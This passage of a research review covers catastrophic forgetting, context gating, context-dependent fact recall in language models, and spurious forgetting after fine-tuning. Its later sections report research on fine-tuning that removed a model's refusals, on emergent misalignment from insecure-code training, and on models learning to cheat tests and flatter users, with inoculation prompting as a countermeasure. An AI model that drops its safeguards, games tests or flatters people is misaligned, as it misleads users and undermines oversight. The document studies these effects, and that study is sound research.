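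After ten digit tasks, gating alone scored 97.1%, against 52.5% for an unprotected network. Much of its later decline came from tasks sharing weights. Each new task reuses about 4% of the first task's weights between the hidden layers, so nine later tasks leave $0.96^9 \approx 69\%$ of them untouched, but 99 later tasks leave only $0.96^{99} \approx 2\%$. Tasks share even more of the weights from the pixels and to the outputs, because gating silences units at only one end of those weights.

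The two methods complement each other. Weight protection preserves the connections that tasks share, and gating leaves some weights little used and so available for new tasks. During the hundredth task, the weights between the hidden layers moved almost seven times as far in the network with both methods as in the one with weight protection alone, yet the important weights moved less. After 500 digit tasks, the combination scored 90.7%, while weight protection alone had fallen to 54.9%.

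Masse and colleagues also divided the digit network into five separate sub-networks, so 20 tasks still had to share each one. With weight protection and a task label, this network scored 93.1%, a little below random gating.

On the photographs, the unprotected network's accuracy rose from 10.5% to 36.7% when each of the 1,000 kinds of object had its own output and the 990 outputs that did not belong to the current task were switched off. Much of the apparent forgetting therefore came from tasks sharing the same ten outputs.

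### How a learner can tell which context it is in

In these experiments the researchers told the network which task it faced, and Masse and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify the task on its own. Surroundings often indicate the task. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* gives the example of an adult, who may work in the office and drink in the local bar, but not the other way round. A network that grouped inputs with similar surroundings could learn to separate its tasks without anyone labelling them.

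Surroundings can be ambiguous, though. *Contextual inference through flexible integration of environmental features and behavioural outcomes* models a learner that also considers the results of its actions. If two rooms look alike but reward different behaviour, the learner can tell which one it is in by whether its actions succeed. In the simulations, outcomes remained reliable when the visible clues were too weak, and they helped the learner form a separate map for each context.

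Once a suitable signal exists, separating the knowledge can be very simple. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, researchers connected two task signals to a network's hidden units by hand, so that units excited by one signal were inhibited by the other. The network then learned the two tasks in sequence without forgetting the first.

Brains may do something similar with the branches that receive a nerve cell's inputs. SyNergy (2026), a neuroscience research cluster in Munich, describes a simulated circuit in which context-dependent inhibition determines which branches can change during learning and protects the rest. The simulation shows that this mechanism could work, but not that brains rely on it.

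### Memories that only their own context can reach

Gating can also block recall, as a model of associative memory shows. An associative memory is a network that completes a pattern from a fragment. In the classic version, each memory is a pattern $\xi^{\mu}$ that assigns +1 or −1 to every unit, and the connection between units $i$ and $j$ has the strength

$$J_{ij} = \sum_{\mu} \xi_i^{\mu}\,\xi_j^{\mu}.$$

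Units that share the same state in most of the stored patterns push each other toward the same state. If the network starts close to a stored pattern, its units adjust one another until the whole pattern appears. But if the network stores too many patterns, they interfere with one another. In *Neuromodulation—inspired gated associative memory networks*, Goto, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2025) put the limit for a standard network of this type at about 0.13 patterns per unit, or 130 patterns for 1,000 units.

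*High capacity and dynamic accessibility in associative memory networks* (Podlaski, Agnes and Vogels, 2025) describes a network in which each memory belongs to a context, and each context silences its own set of units or connections. The network can recall a memory only while that memory's context is active. Suppose each context leaves a random 200 of 1,000 units active. In context B, only about 40 of the 200 units that carry a memory from context A can respond, too few for the network to recall it. The connections that store the memory have not changed, so switching back to context A makes it accessible again.

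The mice that learned under gaboxadol behaved in much the same way, since their fear returned when they were given the drug again. Such an arrangement might be useful because, in the model, silent units cannot interfere, so the network can hold more memories in total. However, it can reach only some of them at any moment, a trade-off between capacity and accessibility that Podlaski and colleagues emphasise.

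They also tried choosing the silenced connections deliberately, switching off those that made a context's memories unstable. This raised capacity much further than random gating did and made it possible to recall one memory in several contexts. It worked even when the connection strengths were random numbers with no information about the memories. In that case the information lies in which connections are silenced, so someone who searched only the connection strengths would not find the memories.

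Goto and colleagues obtained a related result without any context signal. Above the usual limit, their ungated network often moved close to the right pattern and then drifted away. They added gates that respond to the network's own activity and can stop a unit from changing. With these gates, the network stayed near the pattern even though the connection strengths were unchanged. How closely it matched the memory depended on how good the initial cue was, so this is weaker than full recall from a fragment.

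### The cost of keeping knowledge apart

Separation also prevents useful sharing. *Reconciling shared versus context-specific information in a neural network model* gives the example of someone learning Norwegian and Swedish. "Water" is "vann" in Norwegian and "vatten" in Swedish, so mixing the languages causes mistakes. But "book" is "bok" in both, and a learner who kept the languages completely separate would have to learn it twice. Language models can repeat work in a similar way when they learn the same structure separately in each language.

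Gating reduces the overlap between tasks. By the formula for interference, this means a new task does less damage to an old one, but also helps it less when the two have something in common. The scrambled digits hide this drawback because each scrambling puts the useful pixels in different places. One task therefore offers little help with the next, and a test of this kind mainly rewards keeping tasks separate.

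Masse and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably does not support transfer in its current form. They suggest giving each group of units a basic skill and using the context to activate the groups a task needs. An earlier system, PathNet, learned a new task faster by searching for parts of a network that the task could reuse. But it needed a lot of computation and had shown transfer only from one task to a second. Masse and colleagues add that activating the right skills may be impractical if each skill is spread across all the network's units, as tends to happen in ordinary training.

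## Why can a language model recall a fact in one context and not in another?

Language models recall a fact most reliably when the prompt resembles the text they learned it from. Asking the question in reverse, or in another language, can make the same model fail. The two main explanations are that the model stores the fact once, in a form that some prompts fail to reach, and that it stores separate copies for separate contexts, as firefighters in bushfire studies kept separate rules for back-burns and other fires. The difference matters for unlearning because removing one of several copies would leave the others in place.

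### Five profiles of a fact

Calderon and colleagues ran the largest comparison of encoding and recall, which covered 13 models, from Google's small Gemma 3 models to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each of 2,150 facts, they used ten questions: two that tested encoding, four that tested recall, and a multiple-choice version of each recall question.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. In the encoding test, the model gets the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name. In the recall test, it gets no article. Two direct questions ask who the bassist was, and two reverse questions ask which band he formed with the other three.

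A fact counts as known only if the model passes all four of these questions, whereas passing either version of the encoding test is enough for it to count as encoded. The models answered the recall questions both with and without thinking, which here means producing intermediate text before the answer. Combining the results gives five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile in five of the models:

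| Model | Not encoded or known | Encoded, known directly | Encoded, known only with thinking | Encoded, not known | Not encoded, known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 |

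In the smallest model, most failures look like missing knowledge. In Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, most look like failures of recall.

The strict definition of "known" does not account for all of these recall failures. Even without the reverse questions, GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so it missed at least one of them for about one encoded fact in six.

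Larger Gemma models were considerably better at recalling the facts they encoded, by one measure. The share of encoded facts that the model could not recall, even with thinking, fell from roughly 90% in the smallest model to 41% in the largest. Calderon and colleagues conclude from the same models that a larger model stores more without necessarily recalling better. As a share of all facts, these failures did rise from 13% to 32%, but the largest model also encoded about five times as many facts as the smallest.

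Recall is worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. Earlier researchers mostly took errors about rare facts as a sign that models lacked the capacity to store them.

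### Does completing the passage prove storage?

All of these figures are based on the assumption that a model has stored a fact if it can complete the original passage. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reviews several reasons to doubt this. A correct answer can come from a bias in the prompt, from words that often occur together, or from a guess. For example, an article about a band from Glasgow makes some surnames more likely than others, even for a model whose training data never mentioned the band.

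Calderon and colleagues screened out guessable facts, then also repeated the analysis with the required share of correct answers raised from 50% to 99%. With eight attempts, this means every gradable answer must be correct. The leading models still encoded nearly all the facts, so occasional lucky guesses cannot explain the result.

However, a model that guesses well might give the same correct guess eight times, and larger models are probably better at guessing. One way to measure this would be to test models on similar passages about events that happened after their training ended. Any correct completions would have to be guesses, and their frequency would show how much to subtract for guessing.

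The test also classifies each fact as either stored or not stored, with no degrees in between. A long passage is a very strong cue and may bring out a fact that the model has stored only weakly. The low recall of obscure facts could therefore reflect weak storage as well as poor access. A better way of asking would help with both problems, while more training on the fact would help with weak storage.

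### Why thinking helps with simple questions

Thinking helps models recall facts, which is surprising for a fact like the name of a band's bassist, since recalling it takes no chain of deductions. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but not recalled directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

Calderon and colleagues found that, with thinking, models trained to think gave the correct answer in more of their eight attempts. They therefore rejected the explanation that thinking helps these models simply by making their answers more varied, so that one attempt in eight happens to be right. The Gemma models had no such training and produced intermediate steps only because the prompt asked for them. Their answers became more varied, and the number of questions they answered correctly nearly every time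 fell.

Alternatively, a model might work out the missing fact from others it knows. The difference in recovery rates does not rule this out, because inference would also help less with facts the model had not encoded if it lacked the related facts too. Calderon and colleagues still consider inference less likely than better access to a stored fact, since their questions ask for a single link between two things.

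In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) propose that thinking before answering can help a model recall a fact, both because generating the extra text gives the network more computation and because related facts in that text prime the correct answer. For example, a model asked about Oasis's first gig might first write some sentences about the band's early days in Manchester, which would serve as a cue much as the Wikipedia passage does. But they also found that when a model invented facts while thinking, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

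Reasoning models don't necessarily use their thinking well to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four of them on general-knowledge questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The models recalled more with the instruction, although they don't need it for mathematics or programming. Further training that rewarded correct answers also improved their recall.

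### Facts learned in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not produce A when given B. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, whom earlier training text could not have mentioned. For some celebrities the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and for others the description came first. When a prompt reversed the order used in training, the correct answer was no more likely than random words.

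The training loss helps explain this. For the sentence about Barrington, the part of the loss that links her to the film is

$$-\log p(\text{film} \mid \text{Daphne Barrington is the director of}).$$

The reverse question depends on a different probability,

$$p(\text{Daphne Barrington} \mid \text{the director of the film is}),$$

which does not appear in the loss at all. A person would infer one from the other, but training does not require the network to do so.

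Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that the reversal curse is not a fundamental limit of models that predict text from left to right, contrary to what many researchers thought. By changing the fine-tuning data, they got a one-billion-parameter model to succeed on 50% of reversal tasks. The same model scored close to zero when they trained it on forward statements alone.

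Models' failure to recall a fact in reverse seems to come from word order rather than from misunderstanding relations such as "husband of" and "wife of". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) describes controlled experiments that separated the meaning of a relation from the order of the words. Training on both orders made accuracy nearly the same in both directions.

Calderon and colleagues treat the reversal curse as a failure of recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the direct order and 74% in the reverse order, and thinking reduced this gap from 9 percentage points to 2. When the models only had to choose the right answer from four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. They infer that the models store the association in both directions but have difficulty producing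 the answer in one of them.

Multiple-choice results are weak evidence for that inference because the prompt contains the correct answer. If "Love and Money" is among the options, a model could choose correctly using only the forward association, from the band to its bassist, who is the man in the question.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, also give reason to doubt that a model holds one fact that works in both directions. They examined the internal activity of networks trained with methods that overcome the reversal curse. To succeed, training had to make the model predict the thing that normally comes first, such as Barrington's name. Even then, they found little sign of a single representation of each fact, and their measurements suggest that the networks stored the forward and reverse versions separately.

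If so, a model that fails on a reverse question may never have formed the reverse entry. The knowledge would still not be absent in Deeb and Roger's sense, because the weights contain the fact in its forward form. But if a model had both entries, removing the forward one would not necessarily remove the reverse one.

### Facts learned in one language

Language can restrict recall in a similar way. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) describes a test of leading models in *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025), which used facts that Wikipedia covers in only one language. When the models answered without thinking first, they consistently failed to recall these facts if the question came in another language. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) counted the facts that a model could recall in at least one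 language. For models with about seven billion parameters, this total was more than three times the average number they could recall in a single language.

Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, tested 14 openly available models on roughly 800 questions in each of 13 languages, each closely associated with a country. The models had to name the country a city, artist, festival or politician came from. Several correctly placed the artist Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not in English, Hindi or Swahili. Llama 3 70B got 2.4% of questions wrong when they were in the language associated with the correct country, and 9.9% wrong when they were in other languages. The much smaller Llama 3.2 1B got 34.7% and 66.0% wrong, respectively.

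Guessing may explain part of that difference. In this design, an Arabic question counts as being in the matching language only if the correct answer is Saudi Arabia. A model that always named the country most associated with the question's language would therefore appear to recall facts better in the matching language. Aggarwal and colleagues found that models do rely on such associations. When a prompt stated that Li Wei lived in Russia, one model denied it because the name was Chinese.

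Whether a model recalls regional facts better in the region's own language or in English can depend on the model. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) compares answers to questions about such facts in both languages. Four leading models scored 4.3 to 9.7 percentage points higher in the region's language, but eighteen of twenty open-weight models scored higher in English. English usually makes up a large part of a model's training data, and for weaker models this may matter more than where a fact comes from.

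A model can answer better in one language than in another even when it doesn't have to recall the facts. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) reports tests of five models in which the prompt contained the evidence needed to answer. All five still did better in some languages than in others. The gap did not shrink when the prompt contained only the relevant paragraphs, so difficulty in searching a long article did not cause it. A model that understands Swahili less well can therefore fail on a Swahili question even if the prompt contains the fact it needs.

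*Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) offers another explanation, that answers may simply vary more in some languages. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 90% of the time in English and 60% of the time in Swahili. The correct answer is the most frequent one in both languages, yet asking each question once will show a gap of 30 percentage points. Asking repeatedly and taking the most frequent answer would remove the gap. This would not help if the model consistently gave the same wrong answer in Swahili.

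A language model may store a fact only once and still fail to recall it in some languages. *PolyFact* (2026) reviews studies of models' internal processing, which suggest that models sometimes fail to convert a question into a form shared across languages, and sometimes reach the right concept but fail to express it in the language of the question.

The most direct evidence that the missing facts are in the weights comes from prompting. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) describes methods that make a model explore other languages when it looks for an answer. These methods improved recall on Goldman and colleagues' test in every model tested. They also improved recall of facts that the training text probably covered in the language of the question. Using another language therefore seems to provide a useful cue in general, not just a way to reach facts stored in that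 language.

### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

A model can also have easy access to a fact and still not use it. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) studied this with prompts that stated a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asked about the country's capital. The study tested 31 models on 47,299 pairs of a country and a false capital.

They also asked the questions without the false statement, to check which facts the models could recall. Most models could name the capitals, but some of the smaller ones could not say who wrote any of the books in the test. Because those models could not recall the correct author even without the false statement, their repeating a false author from the prompt does not show that the prompt overrode their memory.

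For the capitals, the answer depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, even though the false statement stayed the same. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B model never gave the true capital when the prompt used a plain question-and-answer format. When the prompt instead ended with a sentence to complete, beginning "Of course, the capital of", the model favoured the true capital in 95% of cases.

Even irrelevant text could change the result. In Pythia 2.8B, placing 128 tokens about plant biology between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. The same kind of text made false answers less common in several other models. This makes it hard to describe any model as generally following or ignoring false statements in its prompt.

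These large effects are compatible with the results of Calderon and colleagues, who compared formal and natural wordings of their questions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. Both wordings were ordinary questions with no false statement in the prompt, and the tests measured whether the model could find the answer. In Fouilhé and colleagues' experiment, the wording affects which of two available answers the model gives. A model that repeats a falsehood from its prompt may therefore still know the correct answer.

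### The same text in several vocabularies

Howe and Wingate ask why training might lead a model to store the same thing more than once. They call it compartmentalization when a model learns the same structure separately for each form it appears in, such as each language. This wastes data, because what the model learns from one form does not improve the others. It also wastes capacity, because the copies take up room in the network.

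Real languages differ in grammar, vocabulary and subject matter, which makes it hard to say how much a model ought to share between them. Howe and Wingate avoided this problem by cloning the vocabulary of ordinary English text. A model handles each token as a number. If the original vocabulary has $V$ tokens, then token $t$ in copy $j$ gets the number

$$t_j = jV + t, \qquad j = 0, 1, \dots, c-1,$$

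where $c$ is the number of copies. Their vocabulary had 16,384 tokens, so a word with the number 500 in the original became 16,884 in the next copy and 33,268 in the one after. The copies had identical grammar and meaning but no token in common, and nothing in the network's starting weights linked them.

The researchers trained models of six sizes, from about one million to one billion parameters, and divided the text evenly among the copies. Each model processed roughly 131 billion tokens, regardless of the number of copies. A model that treated the copies as equivalent would perform as well with eight as with one.

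The models did considerably worse. To measure the cost, let $T_c(L)$ be the number of training steps that a model with $c$ copies needs to bring its loss on new text down to $L$. The slowdown is

$$\frac{T_c(L)}{T_1(L)}.$$

With eight copies, a model with 41.9 million parameters needed 5.0 times as much training to predict the text equally well (a target loss of 4.5). This slowdown grew with the number of copies.

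Longer training did not eliminate the increase in loss from having more copies. In a model with 14.7 million parameters, the final loss was 3.93 with one copy, about 0.15 higher with two and 0.31 higher with four. Because the loss is a logarithm, the model typically gave the correct next token 14% less probability with two copies and 27% less with four than it did with one.

When Howe and Wingate filled the second vocabulary with random tokens, the model learned English as efficiently as it did without a second vocabulary, but it performed worse on the first vocabulary when they filled the second with English or Russian text. The drop in performance therefore came from learning a second body of structured text in the same limited network, not from the larger vocabulary.

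### Shared solutions exist, but training misses them

Howe and Wingate built networks of this kind that did share what they learned between copies, so an inability to share cannot explain these results.

A language model first converts each token number into a list of numbers called an embedding, which training adjusts. Embeddings normally start out random, so a word's versions in different copies start out unrelated. Howe and Wingate instead gave all versions of a word the same starting embedding and let training change each version's embedding independently. Models trained this way learned as efficiently as models with a single copy.

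They also took a model that had finished training on one copy and duplicated its embeddings and the matching output weights. After further training equal to 2% of the original training, the model handled two, four or eight copies as well as it had handled one.

This example shows that the network has room for a shared solution, but training from an ordinary random start settles on a worse one. One likely reason is that the loss on text in one copy involves only that copy's tokens, so training doesn't directly reward similar embeddings for the same word in different copies.

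### Attempts to merge the copies

Howe and Wingate tried to show models that the copies correspond by replacing part of the training text with translation pairs, in which the same passage appeared first in one copy and then in another. The models learned to translate almost perfectly, but for most numbers of copies their predictions of ordinary text did not improve.

With eight copies, translation helped a model of about a billion parameters only beyond a threshold. The model's loss stayed 0.35 to 0.44 above the single-copy loss when translation was up to a quarter of its training data, and the gap fell to around 0.2 when translation was half. With two copies, more translation made the model slightly worse, raising the gap from 0.15 to 0.24.

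In this construction, a model can translate between two copies without connecting what it has learned about them, because translation requires only a table that matches each token with its counterpart. The model can learn this table and use it for translation, while still using separate representations for everything else. *PolyFact* reports a comparable pattern in real languages, where further training on parallel texts may improve translation without improving recall of facts across languages.

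Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero throughout training, lowered the threshold. When translation made up three quarters of the data, a small model trained with strong weight decay needed six copies instead of eight to benefit. Strong weight decay made no difference with five copies.

Howe and Wingate also tried to align the copies directly, with a contrastive objective. At each training step, they ran 32 passages through the network in two different copies and averaged the activity of a middle layer for each passage. Let $z_i$ be the average for passage $i$ in one copy and $z'_i$ the average in the other. The extra loss is

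$$L_{\text{align}} = -\log \frac{\exp(s(z_i, z'_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{32} \exp(s(z_i, z'_k)/\tau)},$$

where $s$ measures similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. It is small when a passage's activity in one copy is much closer to that of the same passage in the other copy than to that of the remaining 31.

The method closed about 83–84% of the gap to the single-copy model with six or eight copies, and about 26% with four. With two copies it brought no measurable benefit, but this depended partly on how many passages the researchers compared at a time. When they compared 512, the method closed about 43% of the gap with two copies.

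Howe and Wingate have no definite explanation for why these methods work better when a model has more copies of the same knowledge. More copies may leave less capacity for each, so the network gains more by merging them. If so, the hardest case to fix might be a model with just two copies and enough capacity for both.

### Biographies, questions and real languages

To see whether different formats also compete, Howe and Wingate invented 15,000 people and presented the facts about them as biographies and as questions with answers. They trained models with 35 million parameters, which was too small to memorise everything easily, and tested how well each could complete the biographies:

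| Training data | Facts recalled in biographies |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Both formats, separate vocabularies | 51.5% |
| Both formats, shared vocabulary | 18.8% |

The models trained on both formats answered nearly all the questions correctly, so they learned the question format at the expense of the biographies. Sharing a vocabulary between the two formats did more harm than separating them completely, even though the names and facts were the same. This suggests that the formats interfered with each other in the weights they shared.

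The separate vocabularies prevented interference, but they also stopped models from using what they had learned from biographies to answer questions, or the reverse. In the other study of invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied wording made facts much easier to recall in answer to questions. The two findings are compatible, because a network with plenty of spare capacity can benefit from seeing a fact in many forms, while a full one may have to lose one form to store another.

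Cloned vocabularies also provide a baseline for measuring how separately a model learns real languages. Howe and Wingate trained models on equal amounts of English and Chinese Wikipedia text, with either the usual shared vocabulary or a completely separate one for each language, and compared both with a model trained on English alone. In models with 87 to 620 million parameters, the shared-vocabulary results were much closer to the separate-vocabulary results than to the English-only results. This suggests that small models learn the two languages almost independently early in training.

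These experiments do not show that the same thing happens in a model such as GPT-5. The largest bilingual models were undertrained for their size, and Howe and Wingate make no claim about what happens with more training. They ran most conditions only once, so chance could have affected individual results, although similar patterns appeared across several model sizes. The cloned vocabularies are also a deliberately extreme case. English and Swahili texts share names, numerals and borrowed words, any of which could help a model learn that the two languages describe the same world.

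## Does fine-tuning erase knowledge or tie it to a context?

A language model fine-tuned for one task often gets worse at others. The cause could be the catastrophic interference found in simple networks, where new training overwrites weights that old knowledge depends on. But fine-tuning also changes the kind of answer a model tends to give. After training on thousands of medical exam questions, a model may treat a pub-quiz question as another medical exam question and get it wrong, even though the answer is still in its weights.

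### Inferring the task from the prompt

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan developed this idea in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). A pre-trained model can do many tasks, and it has to infer from the prompt which one it faces. In simplified form,

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_t p(t \mid \text{prompt})\; p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}, t),$$

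where $t$ runs over the tasks. Fine-tuning biases the first factor towards the task in the fine-tuning data. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, summarise the consequence: the model stops showing older abilities, but other ways of asking can bring them back. A prompt that looks unlike the fine-tuning data should work well, since the new task fits it poorly.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time when it treats the question as trivia and 10% of the time when it treats it as a medical exam question. If it gives the trivia reading a weight of 0.9 and the exam reading a weight of 0.1, its overall accuracy is 73%. If fine-tuning lowers the trivia weight to 0.3, accuracy falls to 31%, although the model's knowledge of trivia has not changed.

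Another experiment suggested that old abilities survive fine-tuning. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), researchers trained networks to count one symbol, fine-tuned them to count another, and then retrained them on the first. Very small changes to the weights restored the original skill. Fine-tuning in larger steps could alter the underlying computation, but not if the old skill was still slightly useful for the new task.

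### Forgetting that ten examples can reverse

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on invented facts in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 fictitious people, giving each person's birthday, university and four other details. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people, which taught it the question format but no new facts. Finally, they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

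To test whether the facts were lost, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the model saved after 150 steps and to 96% for the model from the end of the last stage. The retraining did not include the answers to the test questions, so nearly all of those answers must still have been in the weights. They call this apparent loss of knowledge "spurious forgetting". The remaining 4% may be real loss.

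They also measured how training changed the weights. During the first 150 steps, the direction that lowered the loss on the new questions raised it on the old ones. Those steps changed the weights in much the same space as the earlier question training had, and appear to have undone that earlier training. Later steps changed the weights in a largely different space, especially in the bottom layers, which process the text first.

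This suggested holding the bottom layers fixed. The table shows accuracy after the last stage, with elastic weight consolidation, which makes important weights hard to move, as one of the comparisons:

| Method | Original questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Bottom seven layers frozen | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| 20% of old questions mixed in | 76.9% | 99.9% |

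Freezing helped considerably, but the model still failed on more than half of the original questions.

Zheng and colleagues found a more extreme case in Llama 2 7B Chat, which initially refused every harmful request in their test. Fine-tuning on ten examples that recast it as an obedient agent reduced its refusal rate to zero, and fine-tuning on ten examples of refusing raised the rate back to about 99%. When they froze the bottom six layers during the first fine-tuning, the model complied with only 1.15% of harmful requests. But freezing six layers also lowered the success rate of teaching a different model corrected facts from 62.5% to 51.5%, so freezing protects a model's existing behavior partly by making the model harder to teach.

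*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes that this kind of forgetting is easy to reverse because it mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model that starts an answer wrongly may never state the fact, even if its knowledge is otherwise unchanged.

### Right answers that fail the test

Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect in models with ordinary pre-training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on MedMCQA, a set of four-choice medical exam questions, using answers that gave the correct option and an explanation. They then tested it on non-medical multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and on two sets of open questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. For the open questions, the table gives exact-match scores, which count an answer only if it matches an accepted one.

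| Test | Before | After fine-tuning | With distillation | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 58.14 | 59.43 | 60.05 | 59.53 |
| MMLU, non-medical | 64.82 | 65.51 | 65.24 | 64.88 |
| TriviaQA | 65.03 | 43.95 | 51.62 | 32.87 |
| PopQA | 19.30 | 11.60 | 15.20 | 3.40 |

Fine-tuning lowered the model's TriviaQA score by 21 points but did not lower its multiple-choice score. Because the two tests cover different facts, Chen and colleagues also asked about a set of TriviaQA facts in both formats. The score on open questions fell from 63.1 to 43.8, while the multiple-choice score barely changed.

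That contrast alone is weak evidence that the facts survived, because the options include the answer and the fine-tuning had trained the model on exactly that format. Stronger evidence comes from tests without options, where the first token of the correct answer was still the model's top prediction about as often as before.

The researchers then examined 300 questions that the original model had answered correctly and the fine-tuned one had not. They attributed 77.3% of these failures to the format or length of the answer. In one example, the model began correctly but then added an explanation, as its medical training had taught it to do. Much of the drop therefore reflects strict scoring and a change of style, and in such cases the model arguably did recall the fact. Putting four worked examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the 300 answers. The examples show the model which kind of answer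 is wanted, so this result fits Kotha and colleagues' account.

Chen and colleagues' remedy, recall-anchored distillation, keeps the model close to its earlier self on general text. During fine-tuning, the model also processes 10,000 passages in the style of Wikipedia. At each position $t$ in the second part of a passage, the original model gives probabilities $q_t$ for the next token and the fine-tuned one gives $p_t$. Apart from a cap on the penalty at any one position, training minimises

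$$L_{\text{medical}} + \frac{1.5}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{w} p_t(w)\,\log\frac{p_t(w)}{q_t(w)},$$

where $w$ runs over the vocabulary and $N$ is the number of positions. The second term is zero if the two models agree. No second model is necessary, because the fine-tuning leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Switching the adapter off restores the original model, so in these experiments the old facts were certainly still stored somewhere.

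The method recovered a little over a third of the loss on TriviaQA and nearly half on PopQA. It recovered much less in another model, Qwen2.5 7B, whose TriviaQA score had fallen from 32.96 to 23.27 and rose only to 23.68.

Replay, which trained the model to predict the actual words of the same passages, made the results worse, but it was the best method in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. This is probably because Zheng and colleagues replayed the old questions in the format of the test, whereas the passages contained no questions for the model to practise on.

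Despite these results, fine-tuning may still destroy some of what a model has learned. *Amuro and Char* (2024) reports that fine-tuning teaches a model the format of a task but weakens abilities the task does not use. Better prompts or brief retraining might restore some of those abilities, but test scores alone cannot establish how many.

### Asking for the trait one does not want

Developers can also use a model's dependence on context to avoid teaching it an unwanted trait. Two teams came up with the same method in 2025 and agreed to call it inoculation prompting. They add a request for the trait to the training prompts, leave the answers unchanged, and omit the request when they use the model.

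In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally, the model learned to do both. When every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals.

The more serious application is reducing emergent misalignment, which Betley, Tan and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts, the resulting model still wrote insecure code but rarely gave harmful answers on other subjects.

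Their explanation is that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising. At each position, the loss pushes up the model's raw score for the correct token by an amount proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If an instruction raises $p$ from 0.01 to 0.9, the push shrinks from 0.99 to 0.1. Training then puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

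To test this, the researchers first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The phrase "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, even though it doesn't mention the language. A similar attempt with Alice, a character who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming solutions that passed the one test shown in the prompt but failed on other inputs. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems properly than before training, presumably because it learned to write valid code without learning to cheat. The method also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. It was sensitive to wording, though. An instruction to behave as if the user's solution were right became much less effective against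 flattery when "Behave" was changed to "Respond". Inoculation also made two of six models more likely to misbehave when asked to.

Part of this success may have a simpler explanation. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that any fixed prompt used throughout training can tie what the model learns to that prompt. Removing the prompt at test time would then weaken both wanted and unwanted traits. This effect cannot fully explain the success, because Tan and colleagues' model still wrote insecure code without the prompt. In addition, an instruction worded much like a successful one, but with no mention of errors in the code, failed to prevent misalignment.

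### Broad changes behind a narrow cue

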